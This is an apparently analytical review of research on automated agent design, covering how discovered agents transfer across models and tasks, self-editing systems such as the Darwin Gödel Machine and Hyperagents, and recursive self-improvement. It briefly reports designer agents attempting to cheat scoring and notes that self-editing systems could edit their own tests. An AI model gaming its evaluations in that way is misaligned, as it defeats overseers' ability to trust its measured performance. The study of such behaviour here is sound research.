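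#### The same 60 puzzles

The three ARC agents were those with the highest test accuracy on GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues mention no new puzzles for the other models, so the comparison appears to reuse the 60 puzzles on which the agents were selected. An agent may have scored well partly because GPT-3.5 happened to produce good answers in that run, and testing it on another model removes that luck. But its prompts may also happen to suit these particular puzzles, and that advantage can persist on every model. The ARC results are therefore better evidence that the agents work with other models than that they would beat the baselines on other puzzles.

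The small number of puzzles also makes the leads uncertain. The best discovered agent led by 14.0 points on GPT-4o, 9.0 on Sonnet and 3.4 on Haiku. The margin of error for the difference would be about 7 points on GPT-4o and 8 on Sonnet if all 300 attempts were independent, or 16 and 18 if the five attempts at each puzzle always agreed. The actual margin is somewhere between these, and some of the noise cancels because all agents faced the same puzzles. The GPT-4o lead is probably a real improvement on this set, the Sonnet lead is less certain, and the Haiku lead could easily be chance.

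#### An advantage that may come from extra calls

Neither kind of test gave the hand-written agents as many model calls as the discovered ones could use. The Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent makes up to seven extra calls for each first attempt that survives. A stronger model writes more attempts that survive, so the agent makes more calls when it runs on one. The paper does not include the code of the other two ARC agents or the three maths agents, so how many calls they make is unclear.

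Extra attempts help with almost any model, and running a program on solved examples exposes a bad one whichever model wrote it. If an agent's lead came from extra attempts, it would therefore carry over well to a new model, but a user could get it without a search by taking more samples from that model.

Changing the model also mattered more than changing the agent. Plain chain-of-thought with GPT-4o scored 17.7%, four points more than the best discovered agent with GPT-3.5. But the two improvements can add up. On Sonnet, the Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent scored nearly twice as much as chain-of-thought.

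### Later tests of frozen designs

No published study appears to have run the original agents, discovered in 2024, on a model from 2025 or 2026. Zhou and colleagues and Jwalapuram and colleagues re-evaluated the method by running new searches with newer models, but they did not test the original agents. An agent such as the Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent might therefore still do well on a current model. The closest evidence comes from other systems whose designers ran a finished program, unchanged, on a different model.

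#### Meta-Harness

Lee and colleagues tested transfer in two domains with Meta-Harness, in which Claude Code designs a harness around a fixed model. For text classification, they searched on three datasets, which involved predicting criminal charges from Chinese case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the chemicals needed to make a given molecule. They then ran the chosen harness on nine datasets not used in the search. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE, a hand-designed system that builds up written notes from experience, and 69.6% for a prompt with 32 labelled examples.

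The harness's lead over ACE shrank from 7.7 points on the three original datasets to 2.9 on the nine new ones. It had or tied for the highest score on six of the nine. Most of the average lead comes from three datasets, where it beat ACE by 8.6 to 12.6 points. On the other six, it trailed ACE by an average of 1.2 points.

This program transfers to other domains because none of its steps refers to a particular subject, such as crimes or diseases. It stores the labelled examples it receives. For each new text, it lists all the possible labels, shows the most relevant example of each, and adds pairs of similar texts with different labels. On a new dataset, the same code fills the prompt with new labels and examples. The Divide and Conquer Agent, by contrast, uses physics and chemistry experts for every question.

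In the second domain, Lee and colleagues searched for a program that helps a model solve olympiad maths problems by looking up similar problems in a library of at least 500,000 solved ones. The search produced 109 candidates over 40 iterations. The chosen program uses keywords to sort each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or a default group, and each group has its own lookup procedure. For a geometry problem, the program returns one hard reference problem and the two closest matches.

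They tested the program on 200 new problems with five models and found an average gain of 4.7 points over using no lookup. They call all five models "held-out", but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the program. The other four were the mini and nano versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The program improved accuracy on all of them, so its benefit did not depend on the model used in the search.

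But most of that benefit comes from looking things up at all, rather than from how the discovered program does it. Standard keyword search gained 3.4 points on average, and a standard method that finds five problems with similar meaning gained 4.0. The discovered program beat the second method by only 0.7 points, and did worse than it on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

These tests are still cleaner than the original ARC comparison because the researchers chose a single harness using only search data, then tested it on new questions. Their third experiment, on command-line tasks from TerminalBench-2, doesn't measure transfer to new tasks because the search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks.

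#### Partial gains on unseen models

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI ran a larger test of model transfer in *HarnessOpt-Bench*. They had five recent models improve simple starting harnesses on four tasks. During the search, each harness ran on one fixed model. They then ran the finished harnesses on two other models per task, and the harnesses kept only part of their gain.

One run suggests a reason. Claude Opus 5 was improving a harness in which DeepSeek V4 Flash answers questions about office documents. Its changes included several parallel attempts at each question, a cheat sheet for the tables in these documents, and code to recover tool calls that DeepSeek had mistakenly written as text. The parallel attempts could help almost anywhere, but the cheat sheet is useful only for these documents, and the recovery code only with models that make the same formatting mistake.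 A finished harness contains all three kinds of change, so its total gain should shrink when either the task or the model changes.

*SelfSearch* (2026) reports a more favourable result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Agents from a search with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.3% and 85.0% of the tasks when DeepSeek V4 Flash ran them, compared with 81.7% for the search's starting agent. Agents from a search with DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 79.2% and 76.7% when GPT-5.6 Luna ran them, compared with 75.0% for the starting agent. The discovered agents did better in all four comparisons, but only by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 tasks, on which these gains would amount to two to five more solved bugs.

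#### What a fixed design loses in a new domain

The original experiments compared an agent transferred from another domain with one searched on the target domain in only three cases. *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-aware Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same comparison for five other systems, all using GPT-4o mini. The researchers trained each system on MATH and ran it unchanged on GSM8K, HotpotQA and a programming benchmark. EvoMAS, which carries over one fixed design, scored 8.5 points lower on average than when trained on each target. That gap is close to the 7.5-point gap on DROP between the best transferred agent and the agent searched there.

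The losses were smaller for MaAS, which builds a different workflow for each question, and for ASPO, the researchers' own method. A system that can adapt its structure to the question depends less on finding one design that suits everything. Meta Agent Search returns fixed programs, which can adapt only through the branches GPT-4o wrote into them. Hu and colleagues note that they searched on one domain at a time and suggest that searching across several at once might find agents that generalize better.

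*AutoRAS* (2026) reports stable results when the same designs run on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and attributes this to building agents from abstract parts that do not depend on a particular model. The benchmark was MMLU, where Meta Agent Search's own designs made little difference even with the original model. Stable scores on MMLU are therefore weaker evidence of useful transfer than a stable lead on a task where design matters more.

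### Patterns and design skill

Later studies provide more evidence about which patterns recur across tasks than about whether the original agents introduced new patterns that transfer. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined 14 finished workflows from AFlow, another system that searches over agents written in code. Although the workflows came from three models and five benchmarks, seven of them had the same structure, a form of self-consistency that runs one prompt three times and then combines the answers. Four of those seven scored below the ordinary self-consistency baseline.

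The same researchers tested expert roles, which are common in the agents that GPT-4o wrote. They used DyLAN, a system that selects a team of role-playing model calls. It answered 53.4% of the questions correctly with experts suited to the task and 54.4% with every role set to a generic assistant. If roles matter this little, a physics expert may not do much harm in a reading task, which would help explain how an agent with unsuitable roles can still work in a new domain. It would also mean that the agent's good performance did not come from its roles.

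Making several attempts and choosing among them is therefore the strongest candidate for a general pattern, but people already knew it. A search can still help by finding how many attempts to make and how to choose. Showing that the search had invented a portable pattern would require taking a new idea from a discovered agent, reimplementing it from a description, and finding that it helps on other tasks. Hu and colleagues did not do this for any of the six transferred agents.

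Skill at designing belongs to the designer rather than the agents, and it can be general without having come from a search. In Ursekar and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5 had the best average rank across the four tasks with each of the two coding tools that all five models used. Seven of the ten pairs of models differed clearly as designers, and those differences held when the finished harnesses ran on unseen models. So some models are better designers than others over a range of tasks. But each run started afresh, so the skill came from the model's training, and the experiments give no reason to think that designing one harness made a model better at designing the next.

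*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which follows agents through a series of research tasks, gives an example closer to that. Claude Sonnet, with access to its earlier work, recognized that a new forecasting task had the same structure as the previous one. It reused its whole training pipeline, recalculated how much weight to give each forecasting method, and dropped one that had started to do worse on the development data. Without access to its earlier work, Sonnet built a different kind of model from scratch. The agent carried over code and a way of working, including which checks to run before trusting the old solution. The researchers selected such cases because they were easy to interpret, so the cases illustrate what could carry over but do not measure how often reusing earlier work helps.

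### A test that would settle the matter

A direct test would run the original agents on a current model, keeping their prompts and structure unchanged. Hu and colleagues have published their code, and their framework calls GPT-3.5 unless an agent specifies another model, so switching most agents should take a change to one setting. The test would be more informative with agents from several independent searches, because one search may have produced an unusually portable agent by luck.

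The questions would have to be new and much harder than MGSM. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists MGSM scores of 87.4% for GPT-4o mini and 78.4% for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Both are far above the 53.4% that the best transferred maths agent reached with GPT-3.5. On a current model, almost any agent would score close to the maximum, so the scores would not show which agent was better. Researchers should write the questions after the models' training cutoff and use none of them to choose agents.

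There would also have to be enough questions. Suppose two agents get different results on a fifth of the questions, and one is truly three points better. To detect that difference in four experiments out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,700 questions.

With the 166 GPQA questions of the original test, the same calculation gives a smallest detectable difference of almost ten points.

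Each agent in the comparison should get the same budget per question, in tokens or dollars. If a discovered agent uses 41 calls, self-consistency should get 41 samples of similar length. On ARC, the hand-written agent should also be able to run its programs on the solved examples and submit the one that does best, since the discovered agents have that tool. GPT-4o had 25 or 30 attempts to find wording that suited GPT-3.5, so the researchers should tune the baselines' prompts a comparable amount on GPT-3.5 before freezing them too.

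If the frozen agents still outperformed the baselines under these conditions, their designs would help for reasons other than extra computation, and on models other than the one they were made for. Running a new search on each new model and domain would then show how much of the possible gain the frozen agents had kept. If their lead disappeared only when the baselines were given equal computation, the earlier transfer results would mostly be due to extra attempts. If it disappeared even against the original baselines, which used less computation, the agents had probably compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

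Testing whether patterns and skill carry over would need separate experiments. To test a pattern, programmers who had never seen the discovered code could implement its main idea from a short description, with prompts written for the new domain. To test skill, researchers could compare DROP searches that start with the archive from an MGSM search with DROP searches that start with a different archive. Both archives would need to be the same length, because El and colleagues found that a longer archive can make the designs worse. The second archive could perhaps contain agents that GPT-4o wrote for MGSM without seeing any scores.

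## What happens when the designer is stronger or can rewrite itself

In the original experiments, GPT-4o designed every agent, and the loop it ran in never changed. Researchers have since tried to improve the designer by swapping in newer models and by letting the system rewrite the designer's code while it runs. Newer models sometimes design agents that beat human-built ones. Systems that can edit their own designer beat versions with a fixed designer, but those fixed designers were very basic, so the results are less conclusive than they look.

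### Newer models as designers

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build the best agent they could for one domain. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that lets a model read and write files and run commands. These designers had 12 hours for competition maths (AIME), science questions (GPQA) or competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), and 24 hours for bug fixing (SWE-Bench) or command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench). They could submit drafts for scoring on development questions and see which answers were right, but a hidden test set decided the final score.

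These designers had far more freedom than GPT-4o did in its fixed loop. They chose how to use their time, how often to test, and whether to improve a program or start again. Every designer worked with the same executors. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was used for maths, science and programming, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for the other two domains.

The researchers tried 39 configurations, each pairing one designer with one domain, and ran each three times. The designers were models available by June 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese open-weight models. Only five configurations beat the human-built baseline on average, four using Claude models and one using DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The table shows the best designer in each domain, with scores in per cent.

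| Domain | Human-built baseline | Best designer | Its average | Its three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 73.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.3 | 76.7, 78.3, 80.0 |
| GPQA | 59.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.2 | 61.6, 52.0, 58.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 55.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.7 | 50.8, 58.5, 57.9 |
| SWE-Bench | 63.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.9 | 64.0, 65.2, 53.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 32.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 39.3, 36.0, 42.7 |

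Two of the five wins are fairly clear. Sonnet 4.6 led by 5.0 points on AIME, and Opus 4.7 led by 6.7 on Terminal-Bench. The other three leads, between 0.2 and 1.9 points, are within the usual variation between runs.

The baselines also differ in strength. On SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, the baseline in the table is Terminus-2, a human-built framework. Opus 4.7 would have won on SWE-Bench too, by 60.9% to 54.4%, against OpenHands, the other human-built framework in the comparison. In the three reasoning domains, the only baseline that Lu and colleagues describe is a minimal agent with standard prompts and no tuning. In 18 of the 21 configurations there, designers with up to 12 hours produced agents that did worse on average than this baseline.

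GPQA may have been especially hard for the designers because their development set came from Humanity's Last Exam, so an agent tuned on it also had to transfer to a different set of questions.

#### Unreliable designers and simple designs

The same designer could produce a good agent in one run and a poor one in the next. Opus 4.6 built SWE-Bench agents that scored 60.0%, 51.2% and 21.6%, and Sonnet 4.6 built GPQA agents that scored 56.5%, 58.5% and zero. The standard deviation between runs was above ten points in 13 of the 39 configurations, while no human-built baseline varied by more than 5.3. At least one run beat the baseline's average in nine configurations, while the average across runs beat it in five. Running the designer three times and keeping the agent with the best development score would avoid many of the failures, at three times the cost.

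Some failures had simple causes. Designers often didn't keep track of the time and ran out of it before they finished. Several agents scored zero because they hadn't saved partial answers when they reached the time limit, so the scoring service received nothing.

A stronger designer with hours to experiment mostly arrived at a simple method for reasoning tasks, a version of self-consistency. The best agents sampled several answers in parallel, varied the prompts so that the samples didn't all make the same mistake, and took a majority vote. This fits what Jwalapuram and colleagues found about voting. Some agents also ran code or adjusted their effort to the remaining time. None of the top agents used a tree search or split the work between planners and workers.

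The best agents for bug fixing and command-line work also had a simple design, a single loop in which the model calls a few tools. The top SWE-Bench agent searched the code for names in the bug report before its first model call, blocked edits to test files, and checked its changes for syntax errors before finishing.

Across all domains, runs tended to score higher when the designer worked longer and waited longer between tests. The number of tests made little difference. This is only a correlation, and a more capable model might both think longer and design better. Lu and colleagues also found occasional attempts to cheat the scoring, none of which raised a test score.

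#### Changing only the model

Most comparisons between designers change more than the model. The GPT models ran in Codex, Gemini ran in Google's tool, and the others ran in Claude Code. The clearest comparison is between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which ran in the same version of Claude Code and designed agents for the same executor.

On Terminal-Bench, agents from the newer model, Opus 4.7, averaged 39.3%, and those from Opus 4.6 averaged 26.2%. All three Opus 4.7 runs beat all three Opus 4.6 runs. Opus 4.7 also finished in 46% less time and took 23% fewer turns, so its higher scores didn't come from working longer. On SWE-Bench, the averages were 60.9% for Opus 4.7 and 44.3% for Opus 4.6, but one bad Opus 4.6 run accounts for much of that gap, and the better Opus 4.6 runs overlap with the worst Opus 4.7 run.

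A newer model didn't always help. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex both ran in Codex, and their agents scored about the same. The agents scored 18.3% and 18.0% on Terminal-Bench, and 24.5% and 29.3% on SWE-Bench, where individual runs varied widely.

Claude models may also have had an advantage in these two domains because the executor was another Claude model. The best Terminal-Bench agent turned on Haiku's extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason before it acts, with a budget of 2,048 tokens. A designer that knows such options can improve an agent without inventing a better structure. This advantage can't explain the maths result, where the executor was Qwen.

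Stronger models have since overtaken the ones that produced all of these results. *FrontierCS 2*, a benchmark from October 2026, gives some idea of the change. It takes the code from published computer science papers, deletes each paper's main contribution, and has an agent write a replacement. The best of 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, passed in 58% of its runs, judged against the original researchers' code. The tasks range from databases to robotics and are not specifically about designing agents, but they require much the same cycle of writing, testing and revising. The five wins in 39 are therefore best read as a result for models from the first half of 2026.

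### A coding agent that edits itself

When a newer model makes a better designer, the improvement comes only from its developers' training. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2025, tries to improve the designer's code during the search. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding problems instead.

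The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads a log of the parent's work on a coding problem and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
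4. The system tests the child on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Unlike in Meta Agent Search, the child can later become a parent and modify itself. If it has acquired a better editing tool, it will use that tool to make the next change.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. Each agent's chance is proportional to

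weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (*score* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *working children*).

An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. The weaker agent can still be chosen, and once the better one has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be chosen next.

#### The system with a fixed modifier

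To test whether self-editing helps, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent always makes the changes. It still adds new agents to the archive, but those agents never modify anything. They write that this version "replicates the approach of ADAS" in their setting. They also tested other ways of choosing a parent. All versions ran for 80 iterations, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the changes.

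| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Self-editing raised the final score by 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, but the version with a fixed modifier still achieved about 60% of the full system's gain on each benchmark. Always choosing the best agent as the parent lowered the score by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, about as much as keeping the modifier fixed. People wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the system cannot edit it.

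The full system also produced more agents that could still edit code. On SWE-bench, 41 of its 80 new agents could (51.3%), compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the original agent made every change. This is more direct evidence than the final scores that the modifying agents had become better at making changes, since a new agent that can't edit code is the result of a failed change.

#### How much the comparison shows

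The evidence for a real difference is reasonable but not strong. If both SWE-bench scores come from 200 problems, the 11-point gap is just outside the margin of error of about ten points. That margin accounts for the choice of problems but not for chance variation between searches. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the fixed version's 28.0% looks unusually low. But the paper reports no repeated runs of the fixed version, which might vary more.

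A more basic problem is that the fixed modifier had to make all 80 changes with the original agent's editing tool, which could only replace a whole file. That agent was deliberately simple. During the search, the full system gained a tool that could view selected lines and replace individual passages, along with a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Some of the gap may therefore come from one poor tool that a programmer could have replaced before the search began. Giving the fixed modifier the better tool from the start would show how much of the gap the tool explains.

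The fixed version also differs from Meta Agent Search in that its modifier works on one parent at a time instead of reading the whole archive, can run commands, and receives a suggestion based on a log of what went wrong. The comparison fairly tests a fixed designer within the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the fixed version's 39.0% is not a score for Meta Agent Search.

Even the full system can improve only part of its designer. The parent writes the code, but o1 decides what to change, using a prompt that stays the same. The method also assumes that getting better at coding problems makes an agent better at modifying itself. This is plausible because both tasks involve editing code, and the gains carry over to other coding work to some extent. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the best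 agent from the Polyglot search. The gain was much smaller when the best agent from the Polyglot search was tested on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

Later researchers found that an agent's own score can poorly predict how well its descendants will perform, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this machine as a successor to the Darwin version.

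### Putting the designer and the agent in one program

Outside coding, getting better at a task such as reviewing papers doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents*, from March 2026, addresses this by putting two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own part. The resulting system, DGM-Hyperagents, keeps the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its meta agent decides what to modify, replacing the fixed step in which o1 chose each change.

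In the initial program, the task agent makes just one model call, and the meta agent has tools for running commands and editing files, the results of earlier tests, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. The researchers ran the program for 100 iterations on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In reward design, it writes the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The search used a walking task, and in the final test the agent had to write a formula that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

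#### The comparison with a fixed meta agent

In one comparison, the initial meta agent made every change in the run, which the researchers again describe as replicating Meta Agent Search's approach. Both versions used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to modify the code. The table gives the median test score over five runs, from 0 to 1, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
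| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hand-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The editable version did significantly better than the fixed one on both tasks. The researchers used a signed-rank test, which compares results in pairs. If the five runs formed the pairs, the p-value could be below 0.05 only if the test was one-sided and the editable version won all five.

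Much of the improvement in paper review, from 0.0 to 0.710, comes from producing an answer that the scoring program can read. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answer in the required format, and in most runs the fixed meta agent failed to correct this. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Meta Agent Search would probably have avoided the formatting failure, because its framework handles the format of replies.

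Reward design is a better test because the fixed meta agent produced working agents there. The hand-written formula rewards height directly, which makes the robot stand as tall as it can. The editable version almost always found formulas that made the robot jump, which raises its body higher, so it scored 0.372 to the fixed meta agent's 0.213.

Researchers adapted one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand, rewriting its instructions for the new tasks. The version that could edit itself had higher median scores on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. On these tasks, self-editing replaced some human work without clearly improving the results.

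#### Measuring skill at making improvements

A good final agent doesn't show how good its designer was, because the designer may have started from a good agent or been lucky. *Hyperagents* therefore introduces a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. It gives a meta agent a starting task agent and *k* attempts to improve it, and calculates

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent.

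The researchers choose the best new agent by its score on separate validation questions. They keep the meta agent fixed during the *k* attempts, so the measure captures how well the meta agent improves other agents without further changes to itself.

They used this measure to test whether design skill carries over to a new domain. They took one hyperagent from each earlier run on paper review and reward design and gave its meta agent 50 attempts at a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They chose hyperagents whose descendants had improved quickly rather than those with the highest scores. In making this choice, they counted an improvement one generation later at 60% of its size, two generations later at 36%, and so on.

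The transferred hyperagents reached a median imp@50 of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the initial hyperagent. They could have scored higher because they started with a better task agent, so the researchers also transferred each half of the program separately.

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
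| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Every run with a transferred meta agent gained at least 0.54, while runs with the initial meta agent and task agent gained at most 0.13. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a system can acquire design skill on some tasks and use it on another. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0, so they showed no such skill.

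The transferred meta agents had developed ways to track their work. One recorded every generation's scores and calculated whether recent scores were better than earlier ones. Another kept notes on what had gone wrong. During the paper-review search, it wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next attempt should combine them. These methods of keeping records are not specific to paper review. GPT-4o, by contrast, could not add new kinds of record to its archive.

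The size of the gain again depends on a starting score of zero, which the initial grader received because it failed to answer in the required format. With four possible grades, random guessing would score about 0.25 on average. A more demanding test started from ProofAutoGrader, a hand-written grader that already scored 0.670. After 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent that could keep editing itself, the best grader scored 0.700 on the same 100 questions. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. This shows that the system can improve a good agent. It is unclear how much the transferred skill contributed, because the researchers report no run in which the initial meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader.

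The advantage also seems to fade with time. After 200 iterations on maths grading, self-editing runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, and those that started from the initial hyperagent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience helped the system improve sooner, but these runs don't show that it led to a better final result.

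#### What still stays fixed

Neither self-editing system can change everything about itself. The table compares them with Meta Agent Search.

| Part | Meta Agent Search | Darwin Gödel Machine | DGM-Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the foundation models | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Code that makes the changes | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Step that decides what to change | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
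| Rule for choosing which agent to build on | No separate rule | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

People also set the number of iterations and the time limit for each. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let DGM-Hyperagents modify its rule for choosing parents, but they kept that rule fixed in the main comparisons to separate its effects from those of self-editing. They kept the scoring fixed partly for safety, since a system that can edit its own test could raise its score without getting better at the task.

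### What the comparisons isolate

These experiments show that both the designer's model and the code around it can affect how good its agents are. Opus 4.7 designed better Terminal-Bench agents than Opus 4.6 with the same tool, executor and time limit. In the maths-grading test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with the same weights, produced much better agents when it ran a transferred meta agent than when it ran the initial one.

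The results provide less evidence that the designer must keep changing. In the imp@50 test, the transferred meta agent stayed fixed for all 50 iterations and produced graders with a median score of 0.630. Self-editing runs from the initial hyperagent reached 0.610 after 200 iterations. A fixed designer can evidently do well if it starts out good enough. The fixed meta agents in the other comparisons did badly at least partly because they were crude, and the advantage of self-editing may be that it repairs a crude designer without human help.

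A direct comparison with Meta Agent Search is also inconclusive. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) report 64.2% on MGSM for an agent that rewrites its own running code, compared with 53.4% for Meta Agent Search. They took the Meta Agent Search score from Hu and colleagues' paper, started their own agent from chain-of-thought alone, and ran six independent cycles of up to 30 iterations. Meta Agent Search scored 67.5% on MGSM when its archive started empty, so the choice of starting point could account for the whole difference.

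Computation is another confound. Each version in the self-editing comparisons gets the same number of iterations, but an edited meta agent can make more model calls per iteration. Some of its advantage could come from using more tokens. Giving every designer the same token budget would remove any such advantage.

A better experiment would compare three designers in the same search: the one-line meta agent, a well-built coding agent such as Claude Code, and a meta agent that had already improved itself. Each would run with and without permission to edit its own code, on both an older and a newer model. All would start from a task agent that already answered in the right format. If self-editing still helped the well-built coding agent, then its benefit would not come only from repairing a poor starting point. Comparing the two models would also show whether self-editing becomes more useful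 as models improve, or less useful because a strong model already works well with simple code.

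## Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement

Meta Agent Search uses one AI system to build others, and on some benchmarks the agents it builds beat those people had built. To count as recursive self-improvement, the system must also get better at building agents. The original algorithm probably doesn't, but the answer depends partly on what counts as part of "the designer", and writers on the subject disagree about that.

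### Three early definitions

The statistician Irving John Good described the idea of recursive self-improvement decades before systems like Meta Agent Search existed. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and expected an "explosion" of progress to follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that an ultra-intelligent machine would far surpass people in every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and so could design even better ones. He expected such machines to design all later ones.

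The argument works because the abilities that improve include design, so each new machine can take over its maker's job. An agent that only answers questions about reading passages cannot design the next agent, however well it answers them.

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) turned the idea into a precise design. A Gödel machine has a utility function, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. Its initial program contains a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a program that rewrites the machine's code, together with a proof that running this program now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine runs the program, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

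If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. It therefore accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is better than waiting. The drawback is that it must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful.

Schmidhuber contrasts this with "hardwired" learning algorithms, which improve a policy through experience but "are not part of the modifiable policy". Meta Agent Search fits that description well. GPT-4o and its loop add agents to the archive, but none of those agents is a new version of the loop.

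Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built a working system on a smaller scale in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Its central part, the "improver", is a short program that takes a solution to some problem, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers gave the improver its own code to improve, but wrote that this is "not full recursive self-improvement" because the weights of the language model, GPT-4, stayed the same.

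If recursive self-improvement required changing a model's weights, Meta Agent Search would not count. Neither would the Darwin Gödel Machine or DGM-Hyperagents, which rewrite their own code around frozen models. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a paper on systems that redesign themselves, drops this requirement on the grounds that much of an agent's performance depends on the code around the model. The weights affect how far a system can improve, but freezing them doesn't determine whether its improvements feed back into the designer.

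### The loop in symbols

Let M be the meta agent, including its model, prompts and surrounding loop, and let A(t) be the archive after t steps. Each step of Meta Agent Search is then

a(t+1) = M(A(t)),

A(t+1) = A(t) plus a(t+1) and its score.

M has no time index because it stays the same throughout the run. In a self-improving loop it would need one, since the designer at each step would depend on what the previous designer produced:

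M(t+1) = M(t)(M(t), feedback).

Zelikman and colleagues write their own loop in almost this form:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L),

where I is the improver, L is the language model and û is a score for improvers. The old improver appears twice, once as the program that does the work and once as the text it works on. In Meta Agent Search, a discovered agent appears only inside the brackets, as text for GPT-4o to read.

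This contrast is useful, but it depends on how we define the designer, so it can't settle the question alone. If we define the designer as D(t), meaning M with the archive A(t) in its prompt, then it changes at every step. Conversely, we can describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as fixed if we define it as a Python interpreter and a frozen model that process changing files. An agent's code is data to the interpreter, much as the archive is data to GPT-4o. It is more informative to test by experiment whether the changes make the designer better at designing.

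### Four tests

To compare designers, let Q(D, B) be the expected score of the best agent that designer D produces with budget B. Every designer starts from the same agents, and researchers choose the winner on validation questions and score it on new ones. The definitions then suggest four tests, each harder than the one before:

1. The products improve.
2. An improvement reaches the designer, so that something the search produced helps to make the next design.
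3. The changed designer makes better products at equal budget, so that Q(D₁, B) > Q(D₀, B).
4. This repeats. The changed designer, or something it produced, leads to a further designer with Q(D₂, B) > Q(D₁, B).

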